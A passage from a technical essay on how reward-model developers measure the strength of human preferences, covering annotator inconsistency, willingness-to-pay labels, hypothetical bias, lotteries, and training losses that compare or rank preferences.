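| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many individuals changed their ratings for the app, but the average hardly moved. The average rating for the reactor fell by 15 points, and one person rated the first reactor wording 100 and the second 0. The first is about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second is about how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdowns. The two wordings may not be equivalent to every reader, because someone might read the second as a misguided question about efficiency. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

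In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. People rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators?

According to the abstract, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Neither figure is well supported, though the effect would be large if they were accurate.

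Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure inconsistency here with repeated items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

A low inconsistency value is supposed to indicate stable preferences, but it can also mean that someone rates everything in a theme near the top of the scale. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 800, the first annotator's inconsistency is 0.02 and the second's is 1. But the second may be distinguishing mild prompts from dangerous ones, and might give the same ratings a month later.

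Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators were more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. They interpret this as a bias that ordinary models of noise would not capture. The limit of the scale could explain much of the correlation instead, because people who freely use the top of the scale have less room to vary.

The 13-point figure is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

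The 18.6% also seems too high. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority judgement changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The published figure probably adds the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. It is unclear how many of the 17 changes are due to consistency without a comparison in which half the annotators are removed at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which a small shift can easily change the majority.

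Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether removing these annotators, or giving them less weight, improves a reward model. Either could make the model worse by reducing the influence of the people who distinguish most carefully between degrees of harm.

### Asking the same question again

Asking people to judge the same items twice tests stability more directly. The test closest to graded feedback comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and called one slightly or much better. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

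| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Either | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

About 18% of judgements in the main dataset were ties, so someone who answered at random in the same proportions would prefer the same response again about 41% of the time. People repeated even their slight preferences more often than that, but a quarter of strong preferences changed within three days. With so few comparisons, the difference in consistency between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The paper nevertheless treats the slight preferences as too unreliable and uses only the strong ones to train and test its reward model. It doesn't report how often people who chose "much better" chose it again, which a developer would need to know before using the grade.

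Other kinds of judgement can be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point, though one point is a quarter of the scale's range. Similarity is also probably easier to judge than preference.

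People may also change their answers because they have learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that annotators who labelled techniques of social influence agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper points out that perfect agreement would have ruled out any improvement in their competence. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again, and their new scores agreed more with each other than with their own earlier scores. It seems more likely that they were settling on a shared standard than that they had no real judgement to report.

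Repeating items to check consistency can bias the result, because people may remember their earlier answers. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking whether an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This needs no repeated items, but it tests only whether the order is coherent, so an annotator could pass while grading the strength of each preference at random.

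### Do the order and the grade survive?

Defenders of human feedback have several replies, but they mostly protect the order of the responses.

Random-utility models, like the Bradley-Terry model, treat variation in choices as information about weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the models don't distinguish these from non-attitudes or from variation caused by wording and position. Non-attitudes do little damage to binary data, because someone who chooses at random picks each response half the time, so the estimated difference tends towards zero. A random-utility model can therefore recover the order of the responses from inconsistent choices. It also estimates strength of preference, but only as measured by choice frequencies, so an obvious typo can look worse than a subtle medical error. It can't determine the right grade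 when someone calls the same response "slightly better" on Monday and "much better" on Friday.

Another reply, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is plausible, is that people judge clear differences in quality consistently. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), people scored arguments individually and compared them in pairs. The argument with the higher score won 75% of the direct comparisons, and 84% when the scores were more than 0.5 apart. This again supports a stable order of preference, but an annotator may always prefer the correct dose to the wrong one and still vary in how much better they call it.

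Of these replies, only averaging could also justify using the grade. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel out over many labels. Averages seem to be reproducible. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers preferences about advertising in model responses, random halves of the data gave nearly the same results, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. When a crowd relabelled 500 pairs of arguments a few months after the first labelling, the share of people choosing each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share.

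But the question stayed the same in these checks. If everyone constructs their answer from the same wording and examples, the average will be reproducible and still depend on how the developer asked the question. The reactor ratings fell by 15 points on average when the wording changed, and more annotators wouldn't have removed that difference. To test whether a strength of preference is stable, a developer has to change the wording or the scale as well as repeat the question.

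Errors also aren't symmetric near the end of a scale. If a response deserves 95 on a scale that stops at 100, and an annotator is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, the recorded score will be either 100 or 75, which average 87.5. The order of the responses may stay the same, but gaps near the top will shrink.

Even perfectly symmetric non-attitudes can distort trade-offs between prompts. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels for a kind of prompt are random and favour each response equally often. If the other labels have an average strength of $g$, the overall average will be

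$$\bar g = (1-q)g$$

Suppose $g = 2$ for both programming and political prompts, but $q = 0.1$ for programming and $q = 0.4$ for politics. The averages will then be 1.8 and 1.2. The better response still wins on both kinds of prompt, but the political preferences now count for two thirds as much. More labels would make these averages more precise without closing the gap between them.

Developers could look for this by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. For graded feedback, the developer should compare the grades as well as the choices. If errors on the two occasions are independent, then

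$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\text{variance of the changes between occasions}}{2}$$

For example, suppose raters grade the same comparisons twice on a scale from −100 to 100, and the change between the two grades has a standard deviation of 20. The error variance is then half of 20², or 200. If the grades have a standard deviation of 25, their variance is 625, and error accounts for about a third of it. The developer should calculate this share separately for each kind of prompt, because grades could be stable for programming and nearly random for politics, and a single figure would not show the difference.

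Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. This option should be separate from the lowest grade, whereas the scale Meta used for Llama 2 combined the two.

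## Is money a better scale than a rating?

A point on a rating scale has no fixed size, so an annotator can give the same three-point gap to a livelier poem and to a corrected drug dose. Money seems to solve this problem, because the dollar is a familiar unit and five dollars is worth five times as much as one whatever the prompt. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better response. If someone would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for each of five others, the one is worth as much as the five together. Rating gaps don't necessarily add up this way. Money also has no upper limit, so an annotator can value one correction 500 times as highly as another.

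The argument assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, which economists call quasi-linear utility. That is reasonable for small sums, but it fails for a correction that could save a life, because the amount a person would pay then depends on what they can afford. A dollar also matters more to a poor annotator than to a rich one, although dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation removes much of that difference.

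### The CardinalPrefs experiments

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 of these judgements. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged pairs of responses from Arena and from an Anthropic dataset. They earned about $15 an hour and never paid the sums they named. They estimated that naming a sum made each judgement 6% to 10% slower than a binary choice.

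The paper is inconsistent about whether the annotators had a budget. The caption of its first figure describes payments "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts". But the instructions described in the appendix include no budget, and the conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work. The annotators most likely stated each sum without having to give up anything on other prompts.

The most direct evidence for payments is still the experiment with three prompts, where training on payments favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials and training on binary choices did so in 83.3%. Both percentages count trials where the annotator was indifferent as correct. The published figures imply that, in the 48 trials where the two methods favoured different models, the annotator preferred the one favoured by training on payments in 32, preferred the one favoured by training on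 binary choices in 4, and was indifferent in 12. One reason for caution is that Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

Another experiment used simulated labels, with a reward model supplying the "true" value of each response. A language model trained on the exact differences in value reached about 50% more reward than one trained only on which response was better. After 2,000 training steps, it had already reached a higher reward than the other model did after 14,000. These labels contained no human error, so the experiment shows what payments could add if they measured preferences perfectly.

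Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real data, once with binary choices and once with payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each version favoured the response the annotator preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style.

| Measure | Binary choices | Payments |
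|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments improved results on substance and worsened them on style, as one would expect if annotators put small sums on style. But the differences are small, most of the figures are close to 50%, and the paper gives no margins of error. The results also depend on a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a looser setting than the main one, the scores on all pairs together were 50% for binary choices and 65% for payments. With a tighter one, both were 34%, which is worse than guessing. Payments did at least as well as binary choices on all pairs together under every setting, but changing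 the setting affected the scores far more than switching from binary choices to payments did under the main setting.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested how well models trained on payments or on choices predict payments for new pairs. Training on payments gave a 56% lower squared error, which they take as evidence that payments contain information missing from choices. That is probably true, but the test favours training on payments, because only that training minimizes this error directly.

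All of these experiments compare payments with binary choices, so none shows that money is better than a rating. Testing that would require the same annotators to give both ratings and payments before choosing between the models. If rating gaps predicted their choices as well as payments did, the benefit would come from recording strength of preference rather than from using money.

### Scaling without a modulus

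Kahneman and colleagues doubt that people can use dollars as a precise scale. They distinguish category scales, which have a fixed top and bottom, from magnitude scales, which have a meaningful zero and no upper limit. In experiments on loudness, for example, a researcher may play a tone, call it 10, and ask people to assign 20 to a tone that sounds twice as loud. The reference tone and its value are called the modulus. Without one, people choose their own, and some use much larger numbers than others for the same tones.

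A willingness-to-pay question is a magnitude scale without a modulus. Suppose one annotator would pay $2, $10 and $40 for three improvements, and another would pay $10, $50 and $200. They agree about the ratios, but the second annotator's numbers are five times as large. If a developer averaged the raw amounts, the second annotator would contribute five sixths of each average.

Two studies show how much this matters. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman and Ritov, 1994), 1,441 visitors to a science museum read short headlines about public issues, such as a threatened species. Some said how much money they would contribute to a solution, while others rated the issue's importance, their support for government action, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. In the other, 899 people eligible for jury service read about cases in which a company's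 product had injured someone. They either set punitive damages in dollars or rated the company's behaviour or the punishment it deserved on a seven-point scale.

The table shows how much of the variance in the answers came from differences between the issues or cases. The rest came from differences between people and from noise.

| Question | Raw answers | Logarithms | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a public issue | 4% | 8% | 23% |
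| Support for government action | 8% | | 26% |
| Satisfaction from contributing | 12% | | 26% |
| Importance of the issue | 16% | | 28% |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 6% | 42% | 51% |
| Outrage at the behaviour | 29% | | 42% |
| Severity of punishment | 49% | | 58% |

In raw form, the ratings distinguished the issues two to four times as well as payments did, and the cases five to eight times as well. Taking logarithms of the dollar answers greatly reduced their disadvantage, especially for damages, and replacing each person's answers with their ranks nearly removed it. People who answer in dollars can therefore put issues in a sensible order, but the sizes of their answers are very noisy.

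Kahneman and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to think dollar answers contain useful information that ratings lack. The table doesn't prove this, because it shows how much people agree, not whether their numbers have the right ratios. If everyone rated both a serious error and a catastrophic one 7, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't show that the second was worse.

However, money brings in considerations unrelated to the quality of a response. In a related experiment on punitive damages, people awarded much more against a large company than against a small one, although they were no more outraged and didn't want a more severe punishment, because it takes more dollars to punish a large company equally. Similarly, an annotator who imagines the user as a hospital asking about a dose may name a larger sum than one who imagines a student, even if both think the correction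 matters equally.

The lack of a modulus is easier to fix in annotation than in a survey. Some of the CardinalPrefs labels have one, because annotators stated them as multiples of a reference improvement. Whitfill and Slocum combined these labels with the dollar labels to get a larger dataset, so their results don't show which method worked better. A developer could find out by randomly assigning annotators to one of the two methods and comparing how much of the variance in each method's labels comes from the response pairs.

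### Training on raw payments

On magnitude scales, the spread of people's answers grows roughly in proportion to their average. This is a problem for squared error, the loss that Whitfill and Slocum use. Suppose the standard deviation is always half the true value. It is then $1 for an improvement worth $2 and $50 for one worth $100, so the average squared error from noise alone is 1 for the first and 2,500 for the second. Noise in a few pairs with high dollar values could outweigh everything else in the training data.

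A model trained with squared error also learns the average answer, which a few people can dominate. The OECD warns that this often happens in environmental surveys, where a small minority names very large sums. If nine annotators say they would pay $5 for an improvement and one says $500, the average is $54.50.

Logarithms reduce both problems. Suppose that each stated sum is the product of the person's own modulus $m$, the true value $v$ and an error $e$. Then

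$$\ln(\text{stated sum}) = \ln m + \ln v + \ln e$$

Taking logarithms turns the modulus into a constant that a developer can subtract, and the error no longer grows with the value. In the example with ten annotators, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives $7.92 instead of $54.50.

But a developer shouldn't use the logarithms as rewards. If a medical correction is worth 100 and a style improvement 0.2, the correction should count 500 times as much. With $\ln(1+w)$ in place of each value $w$, it would count only 25 times as much. That would lose the main advantage of using money, so the developer should average the logarithms and convert the result back to dollars before training.

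Each pair in the CardinalPrefs training data has only one label, so a developer can't average several labels, but could limit the influence of each one. The Huber loss does this by being quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It reduces the effect of wild answers but also slows learning from very large real differences. Extreme answers may be less of a problem in CardinalPrefs than in public surveys. They were rare after Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's answers by that annotator's standard deviation, perhaps because the five annotators had much more practice than museum visitors.

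### Hypothetical bias

People often say they would pay more than they really do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum considered this bias small enough to justify asking about hypothetical payments, citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* by Murphy, Allen and colleagues. Across its 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, but the average was 2.6 and the highest was 25.

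Other estimates vary. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found that stated values were about twice the real ones, based on 462 observations from 87 studies. *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ* (Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler, 2025) found no significant overstatement in an experiment with over 2,100 investors in Germany and France.

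If everyone overstated every sum by the same factor, the bias would change only the unit of reward, but the evidence suggests that people overstate larger sums by a larger factor. In a simple model that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data, a stated value of $7.18 corresponds to a real payment of $3.89, and a stated value of $26.55 to $10.24. The stated values differ by a factor of 3.7 and the real ones by only 2.6. Some of this could be a statistical artefact, since studies with unusually high stated values will include some that are high by chance. But Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more overstatement for expensive products, possibly because people forget their budgets when they don't have to pay.

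This distortion runs in the opposite direction to scope insensitivity, which makes stated values grow too slowly. The two can't be relied on to cancel, because they have different causes and could affect different prompts.

People may also overstate the value of some things more than others. Suppose annotators would really pay $4 to correct a fact and $1 to improve the style. If they overstate both by half, they say $6 and $1.50, and the ratio is still right. If they overstate only the factual correction, perhaps because caring about accuracy sounds admirable, they might say $8 and $1, and the ratio doubles. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the bias in people's average answers has no general relationship to the bias in the difference between conditions. In its reanalysis of three experiments, the two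 biases sometimes had opposite signs. A developer therefore can't infer from a small average overstatement that the trade-offs are right.

In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies and found several ways to reduce the bias, including warning people that respondents tend to overstate values, asking how certain they are of their answer, and convincing them that the survey will affect a real decision. But these remedies aim to lower stated values, and lowering them all by the same percentage would not improve a reward model.

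### When does it pay to answer truthfully?

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, consider "hypothetical bias" a misleading name. They think the important distinction is whether a question is consequential, meaning that respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If it isn't, respondents gain nothing by giving one answer rather than another, and economic theory doesn't predict what they will say. They consider most experiments on hypothetical bias irrelevant to real surveys, because the experimenters tell participants that their answers will have no effect.

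People can have a reason to lie even when a question is consequential. Suppose a city asks whether residents would accept a $20 tax for a cleaner lake. A resident who values the cleaner lake at $30 should say yes, and one who values it at $12 should say no, because lying could only make the outcome they dislike more likely. This holds if everyone must pay when the plan passes, the answer affects no other decision, and the city won't come back with a better offer. But if the city asks for the most each resident would pay, a resident who values the cleaner lake at $12 and expects it to cost them $20 does best to say zero. If contributions are voluntary, residents have a reason to name a large sum so that the project goes ahead, and then let others pay.

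Unpaid annotation questions resemble the voluntary case. An annotator who wants models to be more accurate can give factual corrections more influence by naming huge sums that she will never have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreement with other annotators, which may encourage careful answers. But an annotator who wants the bonus has an incentive to give the answer she expects from others, which may differ from her own.

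Economists can use real payments to give people a reason to answer truthfully. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, a person states the most they would pay for a good, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated sum, the person buys the good at that price. Otherwise they keep their money. Suppose a mug is worth $6 to someone. Her best answer is $6, because if she says $10 and the price is $8, she has to pay $8 for a $6 mug, and if she says $3 and the price is $4, she misses the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to her.

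In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism to measure the value of a card that people could exchange for $2 in cash. The card was worth $2, but the mechanism didn't recover that value. Cason and Plott argue that many participants mistook it for an ordinary auction, in which the price depends on one's own bid. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. Professional annotators could practise until they understood the rules, so this problem may be smaller for them.

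A harder problem is that an annotator who has read both responses already has the information in them, and so has little reason to pay for the better one. Real payments might work for things a developer can withhold, such as a finished program or a long report. Even then, they would measure what the response is worth to the annotator, but the developer often wants to know what it is worth to a user.

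Asking whether someone would pay a stated price is simpler, but each answer reveals little. Someone who would pay $2 for a better response might value it at $3 or $300. Carson and Groves note that such surveys therefore need large samples. Asking each person several of these questions gives more information, and *Truth in Consequentiality* reports that people can answer these truthfully too, as long as they believe they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

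### Dividing a fixed budget

Annotators who name a sum for one improvement at a time never have to trade one off against another. A developer could make them do so with a fixed budget, by showing an annotator several improvements from different prompts and asking her to divide 100 points among them in proportion to their value. She would then have to compare the corrected dose directly with the livelier poem.

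The value of a point depends on what else is in the set. Suppose a dose correction is worth 200, an improvement to one poem is worth 2, and an improvement to a second poem is worth 3. If the annotator divides 100 points between the dose correction and the first poem, the poem gets about 1 point, but if she divides them between the two poems, it gets 40. A developer could correct for this by including the same reference improvement in every set and dividing each other improvement's points by the reference's. If the reference is worth 10, the first poem scores 0.2 in either set.

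People also tend to spread a budget too evenly over whatever options they see. An annotator might feel that every improvement deserves at least 5 points, which would make the poem look far too valuable compared with the dose. Long lists also make the task harder. The OECD describes a similar method, in which people value a whole policy and then divide the total among its parts, and warns that people may become tired or confused as the number of parts grows.

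### Choosing between lotteries

Lotteries measure strength of preference without money or points. Whitfill and Slocum suggest them for future work, and their theory already provides the basis by assuming that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The probability of A in that lottery shows where B lies between C and A.

Suppose a model gives a wrong dose on one prompt and a dull poem on another, and a developer can make only one change. The annotator chooses between a guaranteed livelier poem and a chance $p$ of correcting the dose.

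| Chance of correcting the dose | Annotator's choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | the chance of a correct dose |
| 2% | the chance of a correct dose |
| 1% | can't decide |
| 0.5% | the livelier poem |

When she can't decide, the two options should have the same expected value:

$$p \times \text{value of correcting the dose} = \text{value of improving the poem}$$

With $p = 0.01$, the correction is worth 100 times as much as the livelier poem. She has compared the two prompts directly without having to put a number on either improvement.

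People don't treat probabilities as this formula requires. They often give small probabilities too much weight. If a 0.2% chance feels like 1% to an annotator who values the dose 100 times as much as the poem, she will be undecided at 0.2%, and the developer will conclude that she values it 500 times as much. People also like certainty, which can make the dose seem less valuable to them than it is. An annotator who wants to be sure of getting something may choose the poem even when a 1% or 2% chance of a correct dose is worth more.

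A developer could avoid tiny probabilities by adding an item of intermediate value, such as correcting a figure in a tax return. If a 10% chance of the correct dose is as good as a guaranteed tax correction, and a 10% chance of the tax correction is as good as a guaranteed livelier poem, the dose is again worth 100 times as much as the poem. But errors in the two ratios multiply, so if each is 30% too high, the final ratio is 69% too high.

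### Methods from health economics

Health economists face a similar problem when they compare treatments for different illnesses. In the standard gamble, a person imagines living with an illness and considers a treatment that would restore full health with probability $p$ and otherwise kill them. If they are undecided at $p = 0.9$, life with the illness gets a value of 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Many people are reluctant to gamble with their lives, so they demand a high chance of success, which makes illnesses look milder than they are.

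A standard gamble could offer a choice between a mediocre model response for certain and a gamble between the best and worst responses to the same prompt. This would place the mediocre response on a scale between the other two, but each prompt would have its own unit. Health economists avoid this problem by using death and full health as endpoints, which mean the same thing for every illness. A bad poem and a dangerous dose have no such common endpoints, so a developer would have to choose one best and one worst outcome to use for all prompts.

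The time trade-off replaces risk with years of life. If someone thinks 8 years in full health are as good as 10 years with an illness, life with the illness gets a value of 8/10, or 0.8. People who care less about the distant future give up later years too readily, which makes the illness look worse than it is. Others refuse to give up any time, which makes it look harmless.

An annotator could instead say how long a user should be willing to wait for the better response. Like money, time has a natural zero and a familiar unit, but an hour is also worth more to some people than to others. The question would have to be about waiting rather than how long the worse response would take to fix, because a serious error can be quick to fix. Correcting a wrong dose may take five seconds once someone has noticed it, while rewriting a dull poem could take an afternoon.

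## Can strength be measured by comparisons alone?

Prices, waiting times and ratings all require an annotator to produce a number. She could instead look at two pairs of responses and say which difference matters more, without translating her judgement into points or dollars. For example, one pair might contain a right and a wrong dose, and the other a lively and a flat poem.

As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that a ranking of differences can determine a utility function up to its unit and zero point, which gives a cardinal scale rather than just another ranking. The proof assumes that differences add up consistently and that there are enough options to fill the gaps between them.

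Suppose a developer has eleven versions of a tax answer, each slightly better than the last, and annotators judge the ten steps between them to be equal. The improvement from the first version to the last is worth ten steps. If annotators also judge that making a poem livelier is worth one step and correcting a dose is worth all ten, then correcting the dose is worth ten times as much as making the poem livelier, although nobody has stated a number.

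With only a few options, ranking the differences in utility between them does little to determine the ratios of those differences. Utilities of 1, 2 and 4 give the same ranking of differences as utilities of 1, 4 and 16, but the gap between the second and third options is twice the gap between the first and second in one case and four times in the other. Judgements that two differences are about equal are therefore especially valuable, because they put the ratio close to 1.

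### Comparing two preferences

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. A labeller sees two prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and says which preference is stronger or that she can't tell. Someone must therefore have already picked the better response to each prompt.

Training uses the reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

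$$L_{\text{PoP}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}})$$

Here $\Delta$ is again the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Each training step treats $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues apply the loss to DPO, where the scores come from the language model itself. To keep training stable, they limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

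Take three improvements: a corrected dose, a corrected figure in a tax return and a livelier poem. Suppose the current gaps are 1, 1.5 and 2, so the model has them in the wrong order, and annotators make three comparisons:

- The dose matters more than the tax figure. The margin is 1.5, and the push on the dose's gap is 0.62.
- The dose matters more than the poem. The margin is 2, and the push on the dose's gap is 0.73.
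- The tax figure matters more than the poem. The margin is 2, and the push on the tax figure's gap is 0.62.

The poem is never the stronger preference, so its gap gets no push. When a developer compares preferences at random, one that is stronger than 90% of the others gets about nine times as many pushes as one that is stronger than 10%. To avoid this, Chittepu and colleagues also tried "iterative" sampling, which compares every preference with the same number of weaker ones.

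Their main experiment involved no human labels. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses, and treated the preference with the larger score gap as the stronger one. From about 60,000 preferences they made 120,000 comparisons, leaving out those where the two gaps differed by less than one point. These were the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

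| Training method | Accuracy on choices | Correlation with score gaps | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | |
| Score gap as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Score gap as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Comparisons, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Comparisons, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Randomly sampled comparisons did slightly better than the exact score gaps they were derived from, which is surprising because the comparisons contain less information. One likely reason is that the comparisons provided twice as many training examples, and so twice as much training, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

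Another of their experiments is a fairer test. With 7,500 preferences and only 7,500 randomly sampled comparisons, the win rate was 57%, below the 60% for training on the exact gaps. It rose to 71% with twice as many comparisons and 77% with eight times as many, so more training may explain much of the advantage in win rate. The correlation with score gaps is better evidence that comparing preferences teaches a model about strength, because it was already higher with 7,500 comparisons, at 0.24 compared with 0.19 for the exact gaps and 0.15 for plain DPO.

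In a final experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. The resulting model beat plain DPO 65% of the time, versus 58% for training with score gaps as margins. But its correlation with the score gaps was only 0.14, close to the 0.15 for using the gaps as weights.

None of these correlations shows that the model learned which prompts matter most. The "true" strength in these experiments is a gap between ratings, so preferences for a livelier poem and for a corrected dose could be equally strong by this measure. The instructions for GPT-4.1-mini have a similar problem. They define a stronger preference by "a large discrepancy between the chosen and rejected responses", and a weak one by how similar the responses are. A labeller who followed these instructions literally could mark the preference for a corrected dose as weak because only one zero had changed. It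 would be better to ask her whether she would keep the livelier poem or the corrected dose if she could keep only one.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose a related method for simulated control tasks. A labeller says which of two pairs is easier to distinguish, then judges only that pair. This probably saves effort, but for text it would not measure strength of preference, because an obvious typo is easier to spot than a subtle medical error, which matters more.

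### Ranking several preferences at once

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, learns from preferences ranked by strength. The ranking comes from a signal such as the annotator's grade, the time she took, or how far several annotators agreed. The signal only has to order preferences correctly within a group. A group might contain one annotator's judgements of texts of similar length, so that a slow reader is never compared with a fast one.

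The method then ranks the preferences in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary preference with a strength of 0 at the end. (Kaufmann and colleagues call this an anchor, but it has nothing to do with anchoring bias.) The loss treats the ranking as a series of choices. The strongest preference has to win against everything in the group, the second strongest against everything that is left, and so on:

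$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_{i=j}^{n+1}e^{\Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_{n+1}=0$$

The zero at the end trains the model to score each chosen response above the rejected one. If a group contains only one preference, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The table applies the binary loss and both new losses to the three improvements from before.

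| Improvement | Current gap | Push, binary loss | Push, comparing preferences | Push, ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected dose | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Corrected tax figure | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Livelier poem | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.93 |

The binary loss widens all three gaps regardless of their order. Comparing preferences widens the gaps that should be larger, while the ranking loss also shrinks the poem's gap, so it corrects an exaggerated preference more directly.

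Neither new loss sets a target for how much larger the dose's gap should become. In the first method, if a share $p$ of annotators say that one preference is stronger than another, and training can adjust the two gaps freely, the difference between the gaps settles at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It therefore depends on how often people disagree, as with binary choices. But nearly everyone would say that the dose matters more than the poem, and nearly everyone might also say that the tax figure matters more than the poem. Including improvements of intermediate importance would help, because people disagree more often about differences of similar size. By leaving out close comparisons, Chittepu and colleagues discarded some of the most useful evidence about ratios.

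Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, which has four human judgements of each pair of responses. They trained each reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair, used different signals to rank the preferences, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Signal used for the ranking | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
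| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant. A third of the preferences contributed nothing to the ranking, because annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear" and many "slight" labels had no "clear" label to pair with. Ranking by annotator agreement helped more, matching the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer preference pairs. That figure is misleading as a measure of annotation effort, since calculating agreement took four judgements of each pair. Using the same agreement scores as soft labels gained only half a point, so the ranking itself seems to have helped.

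Annotators in the experiment judged one pair at a time, and the method ranked their judgements afterwards, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can compare two differences. If an annotator said "clear" for both the poem and the dose, the ranking can't separate them. Agreement between annotators has a different weakness, because everyone may prefer the response without a typo even if the preference is slight. The ranking loss would work equally well if annotators directly compared differences across prompts, and that would test the idea better.

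### Response time

Response time is an attractive signal because developers can record it without asking anything extra. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The larger the difference in value, the faster the evidence accumulates. In the version used by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, with the threshold set to 1 and a reward difference of $r$, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

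$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}$$

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
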